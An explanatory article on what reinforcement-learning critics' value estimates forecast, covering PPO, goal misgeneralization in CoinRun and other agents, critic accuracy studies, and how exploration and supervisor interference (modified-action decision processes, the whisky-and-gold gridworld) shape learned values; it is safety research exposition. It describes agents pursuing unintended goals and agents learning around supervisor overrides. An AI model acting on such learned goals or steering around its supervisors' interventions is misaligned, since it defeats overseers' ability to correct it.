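# On-policy value estimates as forecasts of an agent's own behavior rather than its goal

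## Rewards, policies and learned goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward, a score it receives from its environment as it acts. Researchers use it to train programs that play video games and control simulated robots, and chatbot developers use it to shape how their models answer. Many agents have one part that chooses what to do and another that produces a value estimate, a single number forecasting how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation onward.

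A value estimate is a forecast of the reward an agent will collect, which is different from a person's values in the ordinary sense of what the person cares about. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent of this kind on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets one point the first time it manages each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or mining a diamond, and gains or loses a tenth of a point when its health rises or falls. Suppose the value estimate is high at the mouth of a cave. The agent may be on its way to a diamond inside, but the estimate could also be high because this agent is good at mining, or because zombies rarely reach that spot. Distinguishing these explanations takes some vocabulary, which is easiest to introduce with a smaller game.

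### One maze, move by move

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes on an eight-by-eight grid. Each maze contains an object, such as a red cross. At every step the agent moves up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it moves into a wall. It gets a reward of +1 for reaching the object, which ends the game, and −0.1 for every other move. The game also ends after 200 moves.

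A state consists of the layout of the walls, the position of the cross and the agent's square at one moment. An action is one of the four moves, and an episode is one game from start to finish. The policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. In a corridor with the cross to the right, for example, it might assign 97% to "right" and split the rest among the other three moves. In the agents discussed here, a neural network computes these probabilities.

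The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less. Write r₁, r₂, r₃ for the successive rewards and γ (gamma) for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Then

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An agent that stands five moves from the cross and walks straight to it collects −0.1 four times and then +1. Its return is 0.6 without discounting (γ = 1) and about 0.31 with γ = 0.9. A clumsier agent that starts on the same square, wanders into a dead end and takes nine moves to reach the cross has a return of 0.2 without discounting and about −0.14 with γ = 0.9. The starting square and the reward function are the same, so the difference in return comes entirely from how the agents behave.

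Designers choose the discount factor γ. When γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps a little over a third of its value, as does a reward a thousand steps away when γ is 0.999. Some designers do not discount at all. For example, *T1* (2026), which trains a language model on long tasks at a computer terminal, sets γ to 1.

Reward affects a network only during training. The maze agent's only input is a picture of the maze, and the score reaches the network solely as a signal that strengthens some behaviors and weakens others. A reward function therefore describes what the trainers rewarded, and what the network learned is a separate, empirical question.

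### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic training is a common way to turn reward into better play. It uses two networks, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which produces the value estimate. The best-known version is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Both the Crafter agent and the maze agents were trained with PPO.

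Training runs in a loop. The actor plays for a fixed number of steps, usually in many copies of the game at once. For each move the algorithm then estimates an advantage, which is how much better things turned out than the critic had forecast. Suppose the forecast for some square is 0.3 and the agent goes on to collect 0.5. The advantage is +0.2, and the algorithm makes the move more probable. Had the forecast been 0.7, the same result would have been 0.2 short, and the algorithm would have made the move less probable. So the critic is a yardstick. Without one, an agent in a lucky position would get credit for every move it made there, clumsy ones included. (The algorithm often stops short of the end of the game and lets the critic's forecast stand in for the rest.)

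PPO also limits how much one round of training can change the actor. Once the probability of a move has shifted by about 20%, shifting it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy 0 and the best result 1. It averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 with no limit.

The critic learns alongside the actor by regression. Its error at a state is the squared difference between its forecast and the return the agent went on to get. Wilhelm and Ventura (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets*, define the target as the expected return from that state if the agent follows its current policy. The critic's forecasts are therefore specific to this actor at its present level of skill. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) first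 trains an actor to copy an expert's demonstrations. It then trains the critic on returns from additional games played by the copy rather than on the expert's returns, because the copy only approximates the expert and may earn different returns.

The critic is needed only during training and "performs no function at evaluation time" (Wilhelm and Ventura). The actor takes in the picture and outputs action probabilities. Nothing in a standard PPO agent compares the values of neighboring squares and heads for the highest, so deleting the critic's output from the finished agent would not change any of its moves. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports that most people who train language models with PPO deploy only the policy, and that often nobody saves or releases the critic.

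In a plain PPO agent, the critic's value estimate influences behavior only through the moves it reinforced or discouraged during training. The estimate can also help pick the next action if a search procedure is added. One paper used a search that tries several continuations of a text and evaluates each with the critic. On a task of steering text toward a chosen sentiment, this raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points over the same policy acting alone. Some designs also let the actor and critic share part of their network, so that features learned by one are available to the other.

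Many current agents have no critic. For language models, the critic is typically an additional copy of the whole model that predicts the return at every token, or word fragment, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and this takes a lot of memory. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, a method that doesn't need a critic. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that this saves close to half the memory of a training run. *T1*, however, still pairs an actor of 122 billion parameters with a critic of the same size. Value estimates are a feature of some training methods, and an agent can be just as goal-directed without them.

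### Competent at the wrong thing

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) distinguishes an agent's intended objective from its behavioral objective, which makes it possible to ask whether the agent has learned the right goal. The intended objective is the reward function that the agent was trained on and that its designers want it to pursue. The behavioral objective is the reward function that the agent appears to optimize, judging by what it does. The two usually look alike in training but can differ out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike those of training.

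The best-known example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. During training, the researchers always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. In testing, they placed it at random. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it pursues something other than the intended objective. The reward function was correct, unlike in reward misspecification, where the designers reward the wrong thing.

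In a capability failure, the agent stops doing anything sensible in a new environment. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Goal Misgeneralization*, where an agent has to visit colored spheres in a particular order in a three-dimensional world. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

The same agent also misgeneralizes its goal when its partner changes. In training it often had a partner, an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow that bot. Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent avoided obstacles as skillfully as before, but it followed the anti-expert and kept incurring penalties, even though its input included its recent rewards. It scored far worse than a random policy would have. Safety researchers worry more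 about a competent agent with the wrong goal than about one that merely breaks down, because the latter tends to score near zero.

The two papers define goal misgeneralization slightly differently. Shah and colleagues treat a goal as any task that the system's behavior solves well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally, and they apply this to any learning system. They also require that the system be able to do the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do so. In a CoinRun level where the coin is on a ledge so high that the agent could not learn to reach it without long retraining, the agent might run to the wall and earn nothing. Langosco and colleagues' definition would seem to count this as goal misgeneralization, since the agent acts capably and gets low reward, but Shah and colleagues' definition counts it as a capability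 failure. Their definition seems better for finding out what an agent is pursuing, because an agent that passes up a coin it cannot reach has revealed little about whether it would take one it could.

Unlike Shah and colleagues, Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test for whether behavior is goal-directed. The test compares two explanations of a path through the environment, that an agent is pursuing a goal from a list of possible goals or that a fixed rule is reacting to whatever is in front of it. A policy misgeneralizes if its reward in the new environment is low and its paths are more probable on average under the goal-pursuing explanation. On a small grid, the test assigned a probability of 0.9999 to goal pursuit for paths that go efficiently to the wrong cell, and about 0.07 for paths that mostly wander. The researchers generated those paths by script, without training a network,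 so the result shows little more than that the definition can separate clear cases. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they never formally define how low a "low" reward has to be.

### Why behavior in training cannot settle the question

In the example with the coin at the right-hand wall, one agent seeks coins and another seeks the end of the level. In every training level they run the same way and collect the same 10 points. PPO adjusts the actor according to its actions and rewards, which are identical for the two agents, so training does not favor the coin-seeker. An observer who watches the training levels can't tell them apart either. Some ambiguity remains even after the test levels. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's behavioral objective as moving right, while the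 *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same agent as heading for the coin's original location. Both descriptions fit a run to the end of the level.

More varied training helps if designers can guess which variation matters, but that is hard to know in advance. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in just 2% of training levels was enough to make agents go for it far more often.

Experiments have given mixed results on which goal a network learns when training leaves the choice open. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, choosing color over shape. Brown and Young ran a much larger version, training agents on one or two objects and then testing them on 276 pairs of objects. Their agents tended to choose shape over color. The training objective had not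 constrained these choices, but they were far from random. A single score for each object predicted which object in a pair was chosen more often, with about 90% accuracy on pairs left out when the scores were fitted. So these agents had something like stable preferences. One could learn what they were by running the new mazes, or by modeling the training history as Brown and Young go on to do, but hardly by watching the agents succeed at their original task.

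Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that observed behavior may not determine what an agent will do in new conditions, even if its goal is known. They imagine a medical system that chooses between two treatments to maximize a known measure of benefit, and an observer who knows the effect of every choice it could make in its usual environment. If some patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the observer can construct two internal models of the world that the system might have. Both fit everything seen so far, but they recommend opposite treatments for these patients. In other cases, observed behavior can rule out some actions by the same mathematics, but here it rules out neither treatment.

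Shah and colleagues suggest that interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation, might let developers select models that behave well for good reasons. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes an early step by decoding a language model's plans and its representation of its surroundings from its internals during a navigation task.

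Others doubt that networks contain goals at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training a classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier failed, and the paper concludes that networks do not directly encode goals. One experiment is weak support for that conclusion. Very different weights can compute the same function, so raw weights are about the hardest place to look for a goal, and what a network computes while it runs may be easier to read.

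When an agent has a critic, researchers do not have to search for a value estimate. The critic outputs one number per state, in units of reward, and its trainers know exactly which error they trained it to reduce.

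## What an on-policy value estimate predicts

A critic approximates the on-policy value, which is the average return the agent gets from a state when it plays as it currently does. The optimal value is the return the best possible agent would get from that state. The two are easy to confuse because both measure how good a state is in units of reward.

### Two kinds of value

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines the on-policy value of a state s as the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows its policy π from there:

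V^π(s) = E_π( return | the agent starts in s )

E_π averages over the agent's own actions, since π gives only their probabilities, and over the environment's responses. Future rewards depend on what the agent will do, so the chapter defines values "with respect to particular ways of acting". A state has no on-policy value until someone specifies a policy.

The optimal value is the largest on-policy value that any policy achieves from that state:

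V*(s) = max over all π of V^π(s)

Each kind of value obeys a Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can come next. It starts from the fact that the return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. Averaging over what can happen gives the equation for the on-policy value:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) ( r(s′) + γV^π(s′) )

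Here r(s′) is the reward for arriving in state s′, and γV^π(s′) is the discounted value of being there. The environment determines p(s′|s,a), the probability that move a leads from s to s′, while the agent's policy determines π(a|s), the probability that the agent makes that move. V^π(s′) also depends on the policy because it is the value of s′ when the agent keeps following π.

The optimal value has this equation instead:

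V*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) ( r(s′) + γV*(s′) )

A maximum over moves has replaced the average over the agent's own choices, and nothing on the right-hand side refers to any actual agent. Replacing a clumsy agent with a skilled one changes V^π and leaves V* where it was. (Both equations assume that reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. The chapter's general version also allows rewards that depend on the move, as its own example requires.)

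In one example, an agent moves on a grid of five squares by five, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Any move from square A earns 10 points and puts the agent on a square at the bottom edge. Any move from square B earns 5 points and puts the agent elsewhere on the grid. The agent loses 1 point if it bumps into the edge, and every other move earns nothing. For an agent that picks among its four moves at random, the center square has a value of 0.7. Its four neighbors have values of 2.3, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.4, which average 0.75, and 0.9 × 0.75 rounds to 0.7. Under the best policy, the agent moves from the center to a neighbor with the highest value, which is 19.8 under that policy, so the center has a value of 0.9 × 19.8, or 17.8.

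Square A is worth 8.8 to the random agent, less than the 10 points the agent gets there immediately. From A, the agent lands on the bottom edge, where it keeps bumping into the wall, and that square has a value of −1.3 (10 − 0.9 × 1.3 ≈ 8.8). Under the best policy, the agent walks straight back to A and collects again, which makes A worth 24.4.

The chapter's golf example shows how a habit alone can lower a value. Each stroke costs 1 point until the ball is in the hole. A player who uses only a putter needs six strokes from the tee, for a value of −6, while the best choice of clubs takes two drives and a putt, for a value of −3. From a sand trap, the putter-only value is minus infinity because putting never gets the ball out. The putter-only player might still want to get the ball in the hole as much as any other golfer.

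The optimal value is also much harder to obtain than the on-policy value. The chapter estimates that solving the Bellman equation for V* in backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states, would take thousands of years on the fastest computers. One can estimate a backgammon program's on-policy value at a position by letting the program play on from there many times and averaging the results.

### Visits times reward

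The Bellman equation follows the future step by step. With a fixed policy, one can also add up the future place by place. Let M^π(s, s′) be the number of times that the agent, starting in s, can expect to arrive in s′, with later arrivals counting for less. An arrival on the next step counts 1, an arrival one step later counts γ, the one after that γ², and so on. Then

V^π(s) = Σ over s′ of M^π(s, s′) × r(s′)

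*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced this table of expected visits as the successor representation. Dayan represented a state by its successors to help learning, because two states should get similar values when similar states tend to follow them.

In the formula, r represents what the environment rewards, while M combines everything about the agent with the environment's dynamics. M^π(s, s′) is small whether the agent seldom reaches s′ because it turns away, because it tries and fails, or because a locked door blocks it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the split as one between environment dynamics and the reward signal, which is fair only because the transition probabilities in its formula already include the policy.

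The table M^π contains no rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that once one knows M^π for a fixed policy, one can compute the value under any reward function by multiplying and adding. For example, one CoinRun agent runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin. One could forecast its score exactly under a rule that rewards collecting coins, reaching the wall or jumping. So an agent has an on-policy value even for goals it does not pursue. A PPO critic forecasts the training reward because its trainers fitted it to that reward, and it would do so whatever the agent had learned to pursue.

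The same decomposition has a compact form. A fixed policy removes the maximum from the Bellman equation and makes it linear, as *Successor Representation Active Inference* (2022) notes, so one can solve it for all states together. Let v be the list of values, P the table of probabilities that the agent moves from each state to each other state under π, and r̄ the average reward on the next step from each state. Then

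v = r̄ + γPv, and therefore v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r̄

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, and since P² holds the probabilities for two steps ahead and P³ those for three, it is again a table of discounted visits, which now counts the present state as a visit too. (Someone who knows P can also run the equation backwards, from values to a reward.)

The reward factor and the visits are less cleanly separated than they look, because r̄ is an average over the agent's moves and their outcomes. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the formula for the case where reward depends on the move, and there π(a|s′) appears in the reward factor as well as in the visits. The factor that looks like pure reward therefore depends partly on the agent's behavior.

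### Three crossings

Suppose an agent has to cross three consecutive stretches of thin ice, each in one step. The only reward is 10 points for completing the third crossing, and a fall ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, so points earned on the third step count for 0.9² × 10, or 8.1, at the start. If perfect footwork never breaks the ice, 8.1 is the optimal value there.

If an agent succeeds at each crossing with probability 0.95, the Bellman equation gives its values from the last crossing backwards. Just before the third crossing the value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Before the second it is 0.95 × 0.9 × 9.5, about 8.1, and before the first it is 0.95 × 0.9 × 8.1, about 6.9. Counting visits gives the same answer. The agent reaches the far side of the third crossing 86% of the time (0.95³), always on the third step, so its discounted visits there come to 0.95³ × 0.9², about 0.69, and 0.69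 × 10 is 6.9.

Other agents in the same world, with the same reward function, have these values at the start:

| Agent | Completes the third crossing | On step | Discounted visits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never falls | 100% | 3 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| Succeeds at each crossing 95% of the time | 86% | 3 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| Succeeds at each crossing 70% of the time | 34% | 3 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Never falls, but takes a ten-step detour first | 100% | 13 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
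| Heads somewhere else, and its route covers all three crossings on schedule in 35% of episodes | 35% | 3 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Succeeds at each crossing 50% of the time | 12.5% | 3 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

Three of these agents have a value of about 2.8. The first goes straight for the points but moves clumsily, the second moves perfectly but tends to wander first, and the third is heading somewhere else and picks up points on the way. All three have the same regret, which means they fall short of the optimal value by the same 5.3 points. Someone who knew only the value and the rules of the game could not tell which agent it came from.

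The value can also change while the agent stays the same. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) notes that the visits and the reward can each change without the other. If the designers doubled the prize to 20 points, the value of the agent that heads somewhere else would rise from 2.8 to 5.7 before its behavior changed.

The crossings also show that the reward factor can depend on the agent's behavior. In the matrix form, the agent with a 95% chance of making each crossing has 0.73 discounted visits to the near side of the third crossing, and its average reward on the next step from there is 9.5, so the product is again 6.9. The game's reward for that crossing is 10, but the average is half a point lower because the agent has a 5% chance of falling.

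### How a critic learns the forecast

The true value of a state is unknown during training, so a critic learns from substitutes. The Monte Carlo target is the return the agent collected after passing through the state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that the average of these returns for each state approaches V^π(s) as the number of visits grows. A neural network cannot keep a separate average for every state, but minimizing squared error pushes it toward the same result, because the mean is the single forecast with the smallest average squared error. In a thousand attempts, the agent with 95% footwork gets 8.1 about 857 times and 0 about 143 times, so the best forecast is 6.9, even though no single attempt returns that amount.

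The temporal-difference target is the next reward plus γ times the critic's forecast for the next state, r + γV̂(s′). This turns the Bellman equation into a training rule. If the critic already forecasts 8.1 for the second crossing, the target for the start is 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.3 when the agent gets across the first stretch of ice and 0 when it falls. With 95% successes, the average is again 6.9. The critic can learn from a single step without waiting for the episode to end, but its errors spread to earlier states. If it wrongly forecast 5 for the second crossing, its forecast for the start would settle near 4.3 and stay there until the later error was corrected. Training code often blends the two targets, with a setting that controls how far ahead the target uses actual rewards before relying on the critic's forecast.

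Both targets come from games the actor itself recently played, including any random exploration and interruptions in those games. Neither target contains a maximum over moves, whereas methods such as Q-learning include one and so aim at the optimal value.

The critic's forecasts lag behind the actor's policy. The actor changes after every batch of games, and the critic takes a limited number of training steps on each batch, so its forecasts blend the returns of the present policy with those of slightly older ones. If an agent's success rate per crossing climbs from 50% to 95%, its true value at the start rises from 1.0 to 6.9. A critic that has learned equally from both phases will output about 4.0, which is too low for the current policy.

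Training also corrects the forecast only at states the agent visits. For a state unlike any in training, the critic still outputs an estimate, but that estimate has not been checked against any returns. The textbook chapter makes a related point about TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that plays with exceptional skill even though it might choose badly in a large fraction of all positions, because those positions never come up in games against experts.

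A subtler problem is that the critic's input often lacks relevant information. The definition of V^π assumes that the state includes everything about the past that matters for the future, which textbooks call the Markov property. Suppose the ice is sound on half the days, when the agent succeeds at 95% of crossings, and weak on the other half, when it succeeds at 50%. If the critic's input does not show which kind of day it is, its best forecast at the start of every episode is 4.0, which is too low on the good days and far too high on the bad ones. The lagging critic above also averaged 4.0, but for a different reason.

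The average also shifts during an episode. The agent falls more often on bad days, so good days make up about two-thirds of the episodes that reach the second crossing. The correct forecast at that point is 6.1, even though the agent has learned nothing new about crossing ice.

A language model that trains on math problems typically gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, without discounting. In this setup, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *TPPO*, the value of a half-written answer is the probability that this model will finish it correctly, so the same half-written answer has a higher value for a stronger model.

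Wang and colleagues also derive how the value changes when the model adds a token. Each token multiplies the odds of success by how often the model writes that token next in answers that end up right, divided by how often it does so in answers that end up wrong. Suppose the chance of success is 50%, and the model writes "therefore" next in 30% of its eventual successes and 10% of its eventual failures. Writing it triples the odds, so the chance of success rises to 75%. The calculation uses only how this model tends to fare after writing the token and does not check whether the step is mathematically sound.

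### How accurate critics are

What a critic forecasts is a separate question from how accurate its forecasts are. A perfect critic would output 2.8 for each of the three agents with that value, so an observer could not tell from the output which agent it was for. A poor critic might output 5, and the observer would then also be wrong about the agent's expected return.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) measured how well a critic predicts its own policy's success, using language models trained with PPO on competition mathematics. At each step of a solution, the model wrote 256 continuations, and the share that reached the right answer was taken as the true value. The critic's forecast counted as correct if it came within 0.05 of that share. Because the share is itself a noisy estimate, even a perfect forecast would miss this margin about one time in ten when the true chance is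 50%. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65%. Some of its errors were large, including high values for hopeless positions and very low values for good ones.

The critic did worse at comparing options. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest forecast to the best one. For most of training, its success rate was close to the one in five expected by chance. Yet the critics looked well trained by the usual measure, explained variance, which was 0.7 to 0.9. Explained variance tracks how much of the variation in returns the forecasts account for. A critic can score well on it by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it cannot tell a good step from a bad one within the same problem.

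The errors also grew toward the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the opening steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memory, while later steps are more varied. Their method drops the critic, has the policy write several continuations from each step, nine by default, and averages the results. This got 70–90% of values right and led to better-performing models. The averages are more accurate, but they still estimate only V^π because the policy itself writes the continuations.

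In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether the critic at least gets the direction right when the chance of success goes up or down. They had an 8-billion-parameter model write eight answers to each of 64 training problems, at five points in its training. They estimated the true chance of success at nine places in every answer, using 128 continuations per place. The critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, about as often as random guessing would. In one answer, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" cut the estimated chance of success by 0.99, while the critic's forecast rose by 0.04.

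The critic's lag behind a changing policy does not seem to explain this. When Wang and colleagues froze the actor and trained a standard critic on it alone, the critic still got only 50.5% of directions right. Their new critic, which builds each forecast from token-by-token changes, got 52.7% right. The gain on this test was small, but full training with the new critic raised the model's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 37.5% to 45.9%.

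Both papers propose a replacement for the standard critic, so the researchers had some reason to make it look bad, although Kazemnejad and colleagues did tune PPO extensively first. Both sets of experiments also used language models that get one reward at the end of a long answer. This is a hard case because many steps barely change the chance of success, and every token in an answer has the same 0 or 1 as its target. Predicting value is probably easier in a game with frequent rewards. Still, someone trying to infer an agent's preferences from its critic would look first at differences between neighboring states, which are the least reliable part of the forecast for language models.

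## How exploration, interruption and self-modification enter the forecast

V^π is defined as if the action the policy picks is always the one that happens, but this is often false during training. Training code makes agents act at random some of the time so that they explore. A supervisor may override a dangerous action, or a robot may damage a motor and lose control of a limb. A forecast can include or leave out these disturbances, and the same state can have a high value in one case and a low value in the other.

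### Two paths past a cliff

Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates this with a grid four squares high and twelve wide. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The bottom squares between them are a cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping onto the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down again. It takes 13 moves, so without discounting the optimal value at the start is −13.

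The agent explores by making a random move 10% of the time. One move in four leads down, so an agent walking along the edge has a 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff on each move. Ten squares border the cliff, so its chance of falling on the way across is roughly 22%.

Two algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, handle this risk differently. Both learn action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect after making move a in state s. After each move, both algorithms shift Q(s, a) a little toward a target:

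Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent just received and s′ is the state it has reached. In Sarsa's target, a′ is the move the agent makes next, even if it is random. Q-learning instead uses the best available move, whatever the agent does next.

Consider an edge square seven moves from the goal, and suppose for simplicity that nothing goes wrong after the next move. Moving right has a value of −7. Moving up or left wastes two moves, for a value of −9. Stepping off the cliff loses 100 points and leaves 13 moves from the start, for a value of −113. Q-learning uses −7 for this square, while Sarsa uses, on average, 0.925 × (−7) + 0.025 × (−9 − 9 − 113), or about −9.8. The chance of slipping on this one square therefore lowers the estimate by almost 3 points. Over ten squares, the reduction is far more than the four points lost by taking the longer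 path along the top row.

In the textbook's experiment, Q-learning learns the values of the optimal route and sends the agent along the edge, where it sometimes falls. Sarsa learns to take a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Both agents have the same reward function, but the Sarsa agent collects more reward during training, although Q-learning's route is better for an agent that makes no random moves. If the trainers gradually reduced the exploration rate to zero, both agents would end up walking along the edge. Sarsa's values there are low because its agent sometimes moves at random, and they would rise as those moves became rarer.

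The textbook calls Sarsa on-policy because it estimates the value of the policy that generates its data, exploration included. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns about one policy while another produces the behavior. An off-policy estimate can describe a policy that neither generated the data nor is the best one. In a blackjack example, a player holding an ace and a 2 against a dealer's 2 chooses at random between taking a card and stopping. Reweighting the results of about 1,000 such games gives a close estimate of how a player who stops only at 20 or 21 would do from the same hand. That player would lose 0.277 of the stake on average.

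Expected Sarsa shows how closely Sarsa and Q-learning are related. Sarsa uses the estimate for one sampled next move, while Expected Sarsa averages the estimates for all possible next moves, weighted by a policy's probabilities. If that policy is the exploring one, the algorithm behaves like Sarsa with less noise. If the policy always picks the move with the highest estimate, the average becomes a maximum and the algorithm is exactly Q-learning.

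### Whisky and gold

The agent on the cliff explores at the same rate everywhere. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a task in which the agent can change its own exploration rate. The agent crosses a small grid to reach a gold coin, which is worth 50 points and ends the episode, and it loses 1 point per step. A flask of whisky on the way gives it 5 points but raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its later moves are random. Leike and colleagues want the agent to walk around the flask, and they call the task a test of robustness to self-modification because one of the agent's own actions changes how it will act later.

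A drunk agent that tries to move right does so 32.5% of the time (10% on purpose and 22.5% by luck), and it moves left 22.5% of the time. Away from the walls, it therefore advances a tenth of a square per move on average, so it needs about ten moves to cover a square that a sober agent could cover in one. At 1 point per move, it loses the 5-point bonus before it has advanced one square. If the forecast includes these later random moves, drinking the whisky looks like a bad choice. If the forecast assumes best play after the drink, the gold seems only a few moves away, and the whisky appears to add 5 points with no downside.

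Leike and colleagues tested two versions of Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. The standard version drank the whisky and scored lower than the version with Sarsa's update rule, which learned to avoid it. They trained each version for a million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. They left out A2C, an actor-critic agent used in their other tasks, because it does not explore by making random moves at a set rate, which is what the whisky changes.

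The standard version drank the whisky only because the researchers had limited its targets to one step of actual reward. When the targets included three steps of actual reward before the agent's own estimate, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The agent really took those three steps, whether or not it had drunk, so some of the random movement caused by the whisky entered the forecast of a supposedly off-policy algorithm.

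In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), all four language models tested nearly solved the task without any training on it, with average scores of 43.8 to 47.9 points against an estimated maximum of about 45. These scores have little bearing on value estimates, because the models chose their moves by reading a text version of the grid and nobody trained a critic for the task.

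### The intended move and the executed move

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between their two agents to off-policy and on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that these labels do not predict which agents will take disturbances into account. They prove that one natural version of Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm, learns to behave just like Q-learning when something interferes with the agent's actions. Whether an agent accounts for the interference depends on whether the next action in the update comes from the policy or from the record of executed actions.

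The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. A modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nothing interferes, P_A equals the policy. Otherwise P_A can represent exploration noise, a broken motor, a rule that forbids certain moves or a supervisor who steps in. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who checks how the agent would act in other states before letting it continue.

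There are now two policies. The virtual policy π is the one the agent has learned, and the empirical policy π̇ describes what is executed, so π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s). The Bellman equation for action values splits accordingly:

Virtual: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π(s′)

Empirical: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from P_A(s′, π)

In both equations, R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and E averages over the possible next states s′ and next actions a′. The equations are otherwise identical. In an ordinary environment they have the same solution, which is why textbooks need only one.

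Proposition 4 of the paper states that, for any policy π, the empirical value equals the on-policy value of π̇ in the environment without interference. The proof is one substitution, because drawing a′ from P_A is the same as drawing it from π̇. The empirical value is therefore a correct forecast of the return the agent will collect once action a has been executed and the interference continues as before. The virtual value is a forecast of the return the agent would collect if its chosen actions were always executed. Langlois and Everitt also prove that if an agent always picks the action with the highest virtual value, and its values are consistent with that policy, it reaches the optimal policy and values for the environment without interference. Q-learning reaches the same policy and values.

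In the cliff example, suppose the policy always steps right along the edge, and a separate piece of code replaces 10% of its moves with random ones. The virtual value of the square discussed earlier is then −7, and its empirical value is about −9.8. If the random moves are counted as part of the policy instead, both equations give about −9.8. The agent behaves identically under both descriptions, so the phrase "the agent's own policy" doesn't specify which forecast is meant.

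The empirical equation takes interference into account from the next action onward but not for the action the agent is choosing now. This can leave the agent with no stable policy, because a forecast that is correct for the current policy can become wrong once the agent acts on it. In an example from the paper's appendix, action 1 earns 2 points and action 2 loses 2. Action 3 earns 1 point and lets the agent choose again, with γ = 0.9, but if the agent is certain to choose action 3, a supervisor replaces it with action 2. For an agent that always takes action 1, action 3 has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so switching looks better. Once the agent always takes action 3, its value falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and action 1 looks better again.

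### An agent under supervision

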